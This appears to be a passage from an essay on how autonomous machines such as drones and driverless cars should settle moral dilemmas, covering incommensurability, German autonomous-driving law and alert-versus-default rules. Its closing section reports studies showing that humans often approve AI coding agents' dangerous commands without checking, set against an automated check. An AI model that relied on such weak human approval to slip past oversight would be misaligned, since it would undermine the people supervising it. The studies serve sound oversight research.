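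Wang nevertheless argues against always having a person step in. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and he writes that handing all of them to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could "create severe safety hazards". He thinks the same is probably true of some medical and military systems. His worries therefore apply mainly to choices that are neither frequent nor urgent, and not to the drone with 1.5 seconds to act.

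### Several acceptable orderings

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) defines incommensurability in a way that a program could use. An ordering of the options is "permissible" if a person can hold it without making a mistake. Permissible orderings usually differ because people may weigh the same considerations differently. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level, and incommensurable if permissible orderings rank them differently.

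This allows for degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and think reasonable people could answer either way. Ranking Einstein above Chopin is a little easier, ranking him above Schumann is easier still, and nobody could reasonably rank him below the mediocre Salieri. They call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible orderings favour it.

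Wang proposes building this into software as an ensemble, a set of scoring models with slightly different weights. The system ranks one option above another only if all the models agree. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. He presents this as an idea for engineers to explore and has not tested it.

Suppose a drone has two landing plans. Plan A scores 2 for injury and 6 for damage, and plan B scores 3 for both. Lower scores are better. Three models give injury a weight of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, respectively, and damage the remaining weight. The first model's score for plan A is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6.

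| Weight on injury | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 3 | B |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3 | B |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | A |

The models split, so the system reports a hard choice. If A's damage score falls from 6 to 5.9, its totals become 3.56, 3.17 and 2.78, and the models still split the same way. The small improvement does not settle the choice, as the test requires for incommensurable options. All three models choose A only when its damage score is below 4.5.

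The blood drone's original scores give a similar result. The road scored 10 and the roof 1.5, while the river scored 5 or 1 depending on how severe the designers considered the loss of the blood. Two models, one using each severity, would both rank the road worst, but one would rank the roof best and the other the river. The system could then rule out the road without consulting anybody and report that the choice between the roof and the river is hard. With only one model, the designers would get a definite answer and would not see that the other severity reverses it.

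Designers who use the ensemble still have to decide which weights to allow. Plans A and B tie at an injury weight of 0.75, so if the designers had allowed only weights from 0.5 to 0.7, every model would have chosen B and the system would have reported an easy choice. Still, a range is easier to agree on than an exact figure, and disagreements about the figure may make no difference to most landings.

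Designers may be tempted to settle a split by majority vote, which can fail in a surprising way. Suppose three models rank three landing places as follows:

| Model | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roof | River | Field |
| 2 | River | Field | Roof |
| 3 | Field | Roof | River |

Two of the three models rank the roof above the river, two rank the river above the field, and two rank the field above the roof. Whichever place the drone heads for, a majority ranks another place higher. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which Hájek and Rabinowicz use to explain how each step in a series can be almost an improvement while the end is worse than the beginning. Models that differ only in how they weigh injury against damage cannot produce such a cycle, because the majority ranking always matches the middle model's. A third kind of harm, such as the loss of the blood, makes a cycle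 possible. Wang's requirement of unanimity avoids cycles but leaves more choices undecided.

Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their account to escape a paradox about whether a huge population with poor lives could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) consider the account a step forward but argue that it escapes the paradox only with serious drawbacks. Their objection concerns populations of different sizes, which a drone does not have to compare when it lands.

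### No ranking, but still a rule

A fixed rule may be acceptable even if no complete ranking of harms exists, because a rule determines what to do and can select the river without implying that the river is the better option.

Whether such a selection is justified depends on the standard a choice must meet. On one view, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. If the roof and the river are incommensurable, neither meets that standard. On another view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Amartya Sen, it is enough that no alternative is better. The roof and the river both meet this standard, but the road does not. On the first view, any choice the supervisor made would also be unjustified, so that view does not favor an alert over a rule.

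Wang describes a real case in which researchers prepared a rule of this kind for allocating donor livers. Sending a liver further can reach sicker patients and reduce inequality between regions, but the longer journey puts the organ at more risk. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American records to simulate hundreds of possible allocation policies, including one that ranked patients by urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and how far the livers travelled, and identified the policies that no other policy beat on every count. They left the choice among those to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, the rule ranks patients as soon as a liver becomes available, although nobody has discovered the correct way to weigh deaths against regional equality.

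A rule should still never select an option that every permissible ordering ranks below another available option. ETHAN's strict ranking fails this test if, as seems likely, every permissible ordering ranks saving the hospital's scanner above sparing a walker a one-in-a-million risk. Philosophers object to strict rankings of moral duties for a similar reason. Preventing harm often matters more than keeping a promise, but a very important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm.

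A rule also protects against a series of choices that each look reasonable but together lead to a worse result. Suppose an operator's backup landing place is a roof. A new manager switches to a riverbank that is incommensurable with the roof. The next manager switches to a second roof, which is incommensurable with the riverbank but slightly more dangerous than the first roof. Neither manager chose a place worse than the one it replaced, yet the operator has ended up with a worse roof. A written ordering of all three places would have ranked the first roof above the second.

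### Marcus on conflicting duties

Another worry is that a code must be faulty if it gives a machine two incompatible duties. Many philosophers have thought so, and have tried to remove such conflicts by ranking the duties or adding exceptions. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued against this view in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980).

Marcus compared moral rules to sentences. A set of sentences is consistent if they could all be true together, even if some are in fact false. Similarly, she held, a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in every situation that arises. "Keep your promises" and "prevent harm" are consistent in this sense. They conflict if I have promised to return weapons to someone who now plans to hurt innocent people, but the conflict comes from the circumstances, and there is a possible world where nobody makes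 such plans. The drone's duties to spare people and deliver the blood are consistent for the same reason, and it fulfils both on most flights.

Ranking duties would not remove every conflict, since a single duty can conflict with itself. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and threatens to have both killed if she refuses. No ranking of duties helps her, because she has the same duty to each child.

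Marcus also held that an unfulfilled duty remains in force and that guilt is appropriate even when the conflict was not our fault, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*. Guilt is useful because it motivates us "to arrange our lives and institutions" so that fewer dilemmas arise. For the drone, that could mean a second battery, a route with empty fields beside it, or a reserve of blood at the hospital. If the designers had decided that the river was the right answer and that nobody had lost anything they were owed, they would have less reason to make any of these changes.

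Critics such as Philippa Foot disagree with Marcus about guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but has done nothing wrong. Perhaps the drone's designers should also feel regret but not guilt, and regret might be enough to make them buy the battery.

Marcus later conceded that avoiding dilemmas can demand too much. A person who never promised anything would never break a promise, but would miss much of what makes life worthwhile. Similarly, the hospital could avoid every landing dilemma by grounding the drone, but some patients would wait longer for blood.

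McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, accepts Marcus's point about consistency but thinks it is no comfort to someone who faces a dilemma. A defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and be candid with the court. If the client lies under oath, it does not help the lawyer to know that the two duties would be compatible in a world where clients never lie. The same problem arises when the drone loses power. Marcus's argument gives the drone's designers a reason to prevent such emergencies, but they still need to decide where the drone should land when one happens.

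### Can anyone write morality down?

Moral particularists would object to writing such rules at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that they deny morality depends on a set of true principles, because general principles miss what is complex and unique in each situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". If particularists are right, a drone's designers could never list every exception to its rules.

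One reply is that ordinary people may need a code even if the truth about morality cannot be codified. *Ethics without Principles*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the particularist Jonathan Dancy, suggests that an archangel might do best by judging each case separately, while the rest of us do better with a simpler code that we can publish. Dancy rejects the suggestion because he thinks it treats morality as an institution set up for a purpose, like the World Bank.

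Even if Dancy's answer is right about morality in general, it does not count against a landing rule, which people do set up for a purpose. The hospital can accept that such a rule is a crude substitute for good judgement and still want one for the moments when nobody with good judgement is available. With 1.5 seconds left, a drone without a rule would come down wherever it happened to be.

Particularism is more persuasive when a supervisor has two minutes to look at the case. It gives designers another reason to limit each rule to one route and one cargo.

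### When waiting is worse than either option

Suppose the roof and the river are incommensurable, and in a few seconds the drone will be able to reach only the road. Every permissible ordering puts the road last. The tenants may want the river and the patient may want the roof, but both can see that more deliberation would leave them with the road, which is worse than either. This is the best case for a tie-breaking rule, which picks one of the options left after the drone has ruled out the clearly worse ones.

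Many philosophers accept something similar when two duties are equally strong. If two people are drowning and a swimmer can save only one, few would say that the swimmer does wrong by leaving the other. The swimmer's duty is to save one or the other. By the same reasoning, the drone should land on the roof or in the river, and only landing elsewhere would be wrong. Some philosophers find this less convincing when every option involves doing something forbidden, as in *Sophie's Choice*. The drone is somewhere between these cases, because landing on the roof may injure people who were in no danger before, while landing in the river fails a patient who needed help. Some people will therefore conclude that the river is better. If every permissible ordering ranks the river above the roof, the designers don't need a tie-breaker.

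Publishing a tie-breaking rule before anyone needs it lets others prepare. If the hospital knows that the drone will choose the river, it can keep more blood in reserve. Publication also keeps the operator from quietly changing the rule after finding out who lives under the roof. A published rule can also coordinate several machines. McConnell describes two parents who have each promised their daughter a particular doll when the only shop in town has one left. Either parent can keep the promise, but not both. Two failing drones could similarly head for the same small field. A shared rule, such as giving the field to whichever drone has less power left, would send them to different places.

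The rule could also be to choose at random. Wang notes that randomisation is fast, uses few resources and may be fairer. If the drone always broke ties by choosing the roof, the same tenants would bear the risk in every emergency, while a random choice would divide it between them and the patients. Even Chang accepts that lack of time can be a reason to toss a coin. The drone would have to choose once and keep to the result. If it chose again every second, it could turn back and forth between the roof and the river until it had too little power to reach either.

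None of this justifies breaking the tie early. While the river is within reach for another two minutes, waiting has not yet made anything worse, and a phone call to the hospital may put the river first in every permissible ordering.

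## Who sets the ordering and who answers for it

The hospital and the operator could agree on a landing rule between themselves, but the tenants and swimmers it endangers might want a say. For driverless cars, Germany's parliament has set part of the ordering by law. Its Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, also requires a human on call, so the law combines a fixed ordering with a person to alert.

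### The ordering in German law

The Act added its rules to the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They apply to vehicles that drive themselves, without a driver, in an area that the authorities have approved. Under section 1e, each vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of different legal interests when it must harm one or another, with human life as the highest priority;
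- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it must endanger one human life or another.

Legal interests are things the law protects, such as life, health and property. A car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, and it must not favour a young pedestrian over an old one.

A more detailed ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the car to recognise people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to every legal interest affected, and brake or swerve accordingly. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not rank the people outside below the occupants. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, explains that this "Mercedes rule" responded to a Mercedes representative's statement that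 the company's cars would put their owners first.

"Highest priority" sounds like ETHAN's strict ranking, which ignores probability. But the ordinance requires the car to weigh risks, so probability can presumably count here. Neither text specifies how much risk to life is acceptable to prevent a large loss of property.

The ordering also doesn't settle choices between one human life and another. If a similar law governed the drone, and both a tenant and the patient might die, its only further requirement would be that the choice not depend on personal characteristics such as age.

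### What the Technical Supervisor can do

The human on call is the Technical Supervisor, whom the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The ordinance requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training by the manufacturer and a driving licence.

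Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line. The car is not allowed to decide on its own to break a traffic rule. It stops in as safe a place as it can, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the situation. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. In some other situations the car cannot handle, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, but the car still carries it out.

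This procedure is too slow for a crash. The Act requires the car to alert the supervisor with enough time in reserve, but a child who runs into the road two seconds ahead of the car leaves no time in reserve. Deactivating the car would not help much either, because the car then brings itself to a safe stop.

Even with more time, the supervisor could not choose between two victims, because the car has to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and reject it if it would endanger road users or bystanders. When every manoeuvre endangers somebody, the car would have to reject them all and try to stop. So in practice the ordering governs crashes, and the supervisor helps cars that are stuck.

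### What the Ethics Commission decided

The ordering comes from an Ethics Commission that the German transport minister set up in 2016. Former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired the Commission, whose members included lawyers and philosophers, and it published its report in 2017. Kirchmair traces the Act's three clauses to three of the Commission's rules. Rule 2 sets the aim of reducing harm, Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

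Parliament adopted only part of Rule 9. The rest prohibits "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing some people to save more. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but that the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved in creating them.

In Rule 8, the Commission warned that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. The court decides this afterwards, from the circumstances of one case, and the Commission did not think such verdicts could become a general rule for software. This is a reason to distrust any fixed rule about lives, but it leaves open what the car should do instead.

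The members could not agree on an explanation for the ban on offsetting. The report says in one passage that sacrificing innocent people treats them as mere instruments. In another, it says that programming a car to minimise victims could be justifiable if this lowered every road user's risk equally, because the programming would then have been in the interests even of the people the car later killed. The report still rejects offsetting, but suggests that a car might be allowed to minimise deaths when everyone it could hit is already in immediate danger.

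### What the Act leaves open

If a car's brakes fail with five people ahead and one to the side, the Act's first clause seems to favour swerving, because that reduces harm. The second clause does not settle the choice, since there are lives on both sides. The third excludes only personal characteristics, and the size of a group is not one.

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (*The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, 2022) think the Act probably follows the Commission and the Constitutional Court in opposing offsetting, but they want parliament to say so clearly. Kirchmair treats the question as open, because the Act neither forbids offsetting nor requires a car to protect the greater number. Two manufacturers could program opposite rules, and each could argue that its cars comply.

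The Act does not define "personal characteristics" either. Kriebitz and colleagues describe a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law, and they doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. If it isn't, a manufacturer might be free to give the jaywalker's life less weight.

Kriebitz and colleagues oppose leaving such questions to manufacturers because, they say, companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle them where ethics gives no clear answer. Kirchmair also opposes it, on the grounds that a company has no right to make life-or-death decisions about other people.

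### The dispute over counting lives

The argument against counting lives starts from the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars take this to forbid offsetting lives against each other. The Commission cited a judgment about hijacked aircraft in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others.

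On this view, the person beside the road has a claim not to be killed for other people's benefit, and that claim would be just as strong if there were a sixth or seventh person ahead of the car. The Commission wrote that nobody has a duty of solidarity to be sacrificed for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley cases offer this view some support. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a man off a bridge to stop it. If only the number of deaths mattered, both would be permissible. But the cases don't show that the number never matters, since most people accept diverting the trolley.

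Kirchmair argues for minimising harm on three main grounds. The first is that a car swerving towards someone differs from the shooting down of a hijacked aircraft. Shooting down the aircraft would almost certainly kill everyone on board, while a car's software usually compares chances of a collision, and the person it swerves towards may survive. Kirchmair cites the siege of a Moscow theatre, where the authorities used a potentially lethal gas against hostage-takers and exposed the hostages to it too. The European Court of Human Rights did not consider the use of gas a violation of the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas a swerve is not meant to save the bystander it endangers.

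The second is that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, so a state must justify whatever it decides. If the people in the car's path are certain to die, going straight kills five, swerving kills one, and choosing at random kills three on average. A state that forbids swerving has to justify the additional deaths.

Third, the people who set a rule in advance don't know whom it will kill. Someone who knows they will be one of the six people in front of the car, but not which one, has a five in six chance of dying if the car goes straight on and a one in six chance if it swerves. Kirchmair suggests that all road users form a community that shares such dangers, and that they could accept in advance a rule favouring the larger group.

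This third argument seems the strongest, but it assumes that people are equally likely to be in either group. Someone who cycles to work alone will nearly always be in the smaller group when the other group is on a full bus. A rule that counts lives makes that person worse off, so the Commission's condition that the programming lower everyone's risk equally would be hard to meet.

In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people, most respondents wanted a car to save five people even if one died as a result. Kirchmair takes this as a reason to question the German position but not as proof that it is wrong. He concludes that the Convention probably neither forbids nor requires a car to favour the larger group, and that only the Court can settle the matter.

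One could accept part of each side's case. A car could minimise deaths among people already in its path, as the Commission considered, without ever steering towards someone who was safe. Engineers would still have to define who counts as already in danger when a car is sliding and its path is uncertain.

### Rules since 2021

Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in May 2026, but the three clauses remain in force. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), the transport committee's report on the amendment, shows that the changes mainly concerned matters such as digital driving licences and parking. The only proposed changes to the ordinance on autonomous vehicles were to the rules for testing them.

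A European Union regulation of 2022 contains similar principles. It forbids weighting by personal characteristics and giving people outside the car lower priority than people inside it. It also says a car's strategy should take account of road users' vulnerability. A cyclist is vulnerable because of how they travel, but a frail pedestrian may be vulnerable because of age, which the ban on weighting by personal characteristics seems to stop cars from considering. The regulation requires cars to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but does not specify whether this includes steering towards the smaller group.

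Few cars have had to follow these rules so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, states that as of May 2026, driverless vehicles could get European approval only in small series of up to 1,500 a year. Kirchmair found no US federal or state rule on such dilemmas in 2023.

### One choice or thousands

If a machine is not itself morally responsible, it makes decisions as a proxy for somebody else. It might act for its user, such as a driver, who faces one choice at a time. Or it might act for a designer or regulator, such as a parliament, whose rule for every car settles thousands of choices at once. The user and the rule-maker may have good reason to treat the same risk differently. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem.

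Suppose the operator has one drone ready and two hospitals need blood. Blood sent to the first will certainly save one patient. Blood sent to the second has a 40% chance of arriving in time to save three patients, and otherwise will save nobody. A dispatcher facing this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But over 1,000 such choices, a policy of always picking the certain rescue saves 1,000 people, while a policy of always picking the second hospital saves about 1,200. If the flights succeed or fail independently, the chance that the second policy saves fewer people than the first is less than 1 in 50,000.

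Small risks can also add up over many decisions. A supervisor might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a walker in order to save an expensive drone, and almost certainly nobody would die. But if a rule allows the same risk and is applied in 50,000 landings, about five people will die.

This is a problem for the proposal by Samuel and colleagues that software should make the choice drivers would make with more time. Even if every driver would make the same choice on reflection, each would be thinking about a single crash. Alerting a person does not avoid the problem, because 1,000 dispatchers who each choose the certain rescue produce the same result as a rule that always chooses it.

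But the designer's perspective is not always the right one. Under the policy that saves more people, the patient at the first hospital dies even though the blood would certainly have saved them. That patient could object to being offset, as the person beside the road could, and the same reply applies. Someone who knew only that they would be one of the four patients would have a 30% chance of survival under this policy and 25% under the other.

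The aggregate argument also depends on the flights being independent. If a single storm determines whether all of one day's flights arrive in time, the policy with the higher average has a 60% chance of saving nobody that day. An operator could then have good reason to be as cautious as the dispatcher.

Someone who buys a car may expect it to act for them, and the Mercedes representative's remark appealed to that expectation. Germany forbids cars to put their occupants first, and so has decided that a car should not act only for its owner on this point.

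### Who answers after a crash

German law is fairly clear about who pays. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injury and damage even without being at fault. The exception for force majeure does not normally cover technical failures. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or intentional breach of duty and, unlike a driver, is not presumed to be at fault.

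This protects victims, but an insurer who compensates the person the car hit cannot explain why the car swerved. To explain that, we have to know who controlled which part of the decision.

Under a fixed rule, parliament answers for the clauses it wrote and the gaps it left. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and declare that the car meets the Act's requirements, so it answers for how it turned those clauses into software. The regulator, the Federal Motor Transport Authority, approves the car and can demand access to the algorithms. It must withdraw approval if the car stops meeting the requirements. The keeper has to maintain the car and chooses where it will operate, subject to official approval. The supervisor is not to blame for a swerve that nobody could have prevented, unless they had ignored an earlier warning.

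An alert gives the supervisor more to answer for but does not release the others:

| | Under a fixed rule | Under an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Errors in the ordering and gaps that were foreseeable | Whether the alert came in time, with the information needed |
| Regulator | Approving the ordering, and acting when it proves unsafe | Checking that supervisors are qualified and equipped |
| Owner | Maintaining the vehicle and using it only where the ordering is suitable | Providing enough supervisors and working equipment |
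| Supervisor | Acting on warnings before the emergency | The decision, if there was time to make it |

Records can help show whether the supervisor had time to decide. In Germany, the car's keeper must store data about the supervisor's interventions, commands sent to the car, the software version and any accident or near miss. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim.

The German system is weakest on whether a car should take into account how many people it could harm. If a car swerves towards one person to spare five, parliament can say that it never required this. The manufacturer can say that the regulator approved the car, and the regulator can say that the Act contains no rule about numbers. Each controlled part of the decision, but perhaps none of them understood that they were making it, in which case the tracing condition for human control would fail. Parliament could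 set the rule itself, or at least require manufacturers to state in their applications whether their cars are programmed to consider the number of people at risk.

For alerts, the law currently requires an identifiable person. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from a German industry association, proposes that a company should also be able to serve as Technical Supervisor, with clearly assigned roles for its staff. This would make large fleets easier to run, and a company is the right party to blame if one employee has too many cars to supervise. But it could also mean that no particular person understands the car and expects to answer for approving a manoeuvre. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting companies take the role only if they name the person on duty for each car.

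## Alerts with a deadline and a default action

An operator can combine a supervisor with a fixed rule by having the drone alert the supervisor and carry out a default action if no answer arrives in time. If the drone has 3 minutes of battery left and would land in the river by default, the supervisor has 120 seconds to choose another site. If it has only 4 seconds of battery left, it lands by the rule and tells the supervisor afterwards.

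### A test for when to wait

A simple test, offered here as an illustration with invented numbers, shows when an alert is worth the delay. Let D be the expected harm if the drone carries out its default action now. Waiting adds a harm c whether or not anyone answers, for example because a drone with less power lands harder. With probability p, a person answers in time and brings the expected harm down to H. If nobody answers, the drone carries out the default and the harm is still D. The expected harm of waiting is therefore

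c + p × H + (1 − p) × D

This is less than D when

p × (D − H) > c

If D = 10, H = 6 and c = 1, a timely answer saves 4, so the drone should wait if the chance of getting one is above 0.25.

In the 4-second version, the supervisor has only 1.5 seconds. If p is 0.02, waiting prevents 0.08 units of harm on average but adds 1, so the drone should act at once. In the 3-minute version, p might be 0.9. Waiting would then prevent 3.6 units on average and add 1, so the drone should alert the supervisor.

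The same arithmetic can help to set the deadline, since a longer wait raises both p and c:

| Deadline | p | c | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 60 seconds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 110 seconds | 0.9 | 1 | 2.6 |

On these figures, the drone should stop waiting after 60 seconds, even though the supervisor would be more likely to answer if given 110 seconds. If the drone can start flying towards its default landing place while it waits and still change course, waiting has almost no downside, and the alert is worth sending even for a small chance of an answer.

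### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that a person improves on the default, but a supervisor who misreads the map may send the drone somewhere worse. If H is 12 instead of 6, alerting does more harm than acting by rule, and a higher p increases that harm. An operator could estimate H by testing supervisors in simulated failures and comparing their choices with the default, but the comparison would rely on the same disputed severity scores as the default.

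The chance of an answer, p, also falls as alerts multiply. If a supervisor needs 50 seconds for each alert and every drone can wait 120 seconds, the supervisor can answer two alerts in time. If eight drones fail together and all send alerts, p is 0.25, the break-even value. With ten drones, p is 0.2, and it would be better for all ten to act at once than for all ten to wait. It would be better still for two to send alerts and the other eight to act at once.

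A fleet therefore needs a rule for rationing alerts. The firefighting robot handed a human the decisions that people rated as most morally sensitive, while this test prioritises those where a person could reduce the harm most. These criteria can select different decisions, because a choice between equally harmful landings may be very sensitive even though nobody can improve on the default.

That is also where the test conflicts most with Ruth Chang's view. If two landings are on a par, a human choice may not reduce the harm, but she would still want a person to make it. An operator who agrees with her could add a value v for human choice, so that the drone waits when p × (D − H + v) exceeds c. With D equal to H, p = 0.9 and c = 1, v would have to be above about 1.1. But somebody would have to express the value of a human decision in the same units as injuries. It may be simpler to alert the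 supervisor whenever scoring models disagree about the landing, and to wait only while every acceptable landing place remains within reach.

### Taking control and handing it back

In a car with a driver, the software also has to decide when to take control and when to return it. Narayanan (2019) treats both as moral questions in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*. His model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, the statement "the car's speed is high-risk" is true to degree 0 at 40 mph, 0.5 at 60 mph and 1 at 80 mph.

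The model works in three steps:

1. One program judges whether it is right to take control, given the car's duty to prevent an accident.
2. Another judges whether it is good to take control, given the effect on the driver's autonomy.
3. A controller combines the results. It favours taking control if that is both right and good, and leaving the driver alone if taking control is both wrong and bad.

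Both programs use the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's speed and its position in the lane. Taking control is right and good if all three readings are high-risk, and wrong and bad if all three are low-risk. Each rule applies to the same degree as its least-satisfied condition. If the distance is high-risk to degree 1, the speed to 0.75 and the lane position to 0.5, the rule for taking control applies to degree 0.5.

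The controller's output runs from 1 to 10. Narayanan interprets 6 or more as a reason for the car to take over from the driver, anything below 5 as no reason, and the values in between as a "grey state". In his simulation, about 20% of the samples fell in the takeover range, 74% in the no-takeover range and 6% in the grey state. The car may return control to the driver once the output falls below 5 after a period above it.

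The grey state includes cases where the right action is clear, although it seems a natural place for an alert. Suppose a driver is heading for a stationary lorry at 100 mph, centred in the lane. The rule for taking control does not apply because the lane position is low-risk, and the rule for leaving the driver alone does not apply because the speed and distance are high-risk. With the published settings, the car enters the grey state when it should brake.

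The model also has no data on the driver's state, so it could hand control back to someone who is asleep. Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* lists the 2009 accident of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected automatically and left confused pilots to fly the aircraft. Software that is returning control should therefore wait until the person confirms that they have it, and should have a default action in case they never do.

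Narayanan adapts the model to a dilemma in which a car can hit a child in the road or swerve and kill an adult on the pavement. The decision depends on the risk of death on each path, and the child's youth counts as a reason to swerve. He describes such principles as uncontroversial, though German law now forbids cars to weigh lives by age. He also objects to hardwired moral rules because they give a machine nothing to do in situations its programmers did not foresee. But designers still choose his model's principles and risk curves beforehand, so the ordering is still fixed in advance, though its thresholds are gradual.

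### The case for simply braking

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that moral dilemmas for driverless cars are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. According to *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, an article about their work, two of their reasons are that drivers rarely face a forced choice between two equally bad outcomes, and that such a choice is almost impossible to recognise when it does occur.

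*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that trolley scenarios make assumptions that are hard to combine, since the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. Himmelreich also objects that the scenarios seem to demand a moral answer where a political one is needed. He thinks the harder questions arise in ordinary driving, such as how cars should behave at a crosswalk, because every car will repeat the answer many times. *The Folly of Trolleys*, a Brookings essay, argues that a car makes a series of decisions as its estimates change, and rarely faces one stark choice between known outcomes.

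On this view, a car that detects danger should brake, and any other machine should move to a safe state. Engineers can test a simple response like this thoroughly. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, therefore propose testing cars on common sense rather than dilemmas.

The usual reply is that a large enough fleet will still encounter rare events. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At that mileage, one dilemma per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year.

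But this reply does not address false alarms, which could outnumber real dilemmas because real ones are so rare. If the software wrongly detected a dilemma once per billion miles, it would produce 12,000 false alarms a year along with the 1,000 real cases. If it responded by swerving towards someone, it could easily do more harm in the false cases than it prevented in the real ones. This seems to me the best reason to make braking the default for cars, and to demand very strong evidence before software does anything more elaborate.

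### When stopping does harm

Braking is still a rule fixed in advance, and whether it is safe depends on where the machine is. A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. An automated ambulance that stops because its software is uncertain delays the patient inside. Waymo's waiting taxis added to congestion in San Francisco, and the blood drone can't stop at all.

Real drivers also face choices in which staying on course seems likely to hurt someone. BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a bus driver in South Africa who swerved in March 2015 to avoid two cyclists at a sharp corner on a mountain pass. The bus overturned and three passengers died. The crash gives little reason to favor swerving, and we don't know whether braking in the lane would have killed the cyclists.

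In *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, Schäffner (2020) compared crash software with trolley cases and with human driving, and found each of limited use as a guide. She points out that automation may cause kinds of accidents that human error would not. Accidents caused by unnecessary stops could be one example.

Designers can follow most of the sceptics' advice by deciding, for each place and phase of a journey, whether stopping is safe. Where it is, the machine can stop first and ask a person afterwards. If a car is waiting on a quiet hard shoulder, the person has minutes instead of seconds to decide, and the delay does little harm. Where no safe state exists, the designers have to choose the least harmful default themselves.

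### Approving without checking

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, already combine rules with alerts on a large scale. Many pause to ask permission before acting. Few of these requests involve moral dilemmas, but they show what people do when alerts become routine.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

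Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. People can also do better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two threats in three, but about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to find them.

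Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

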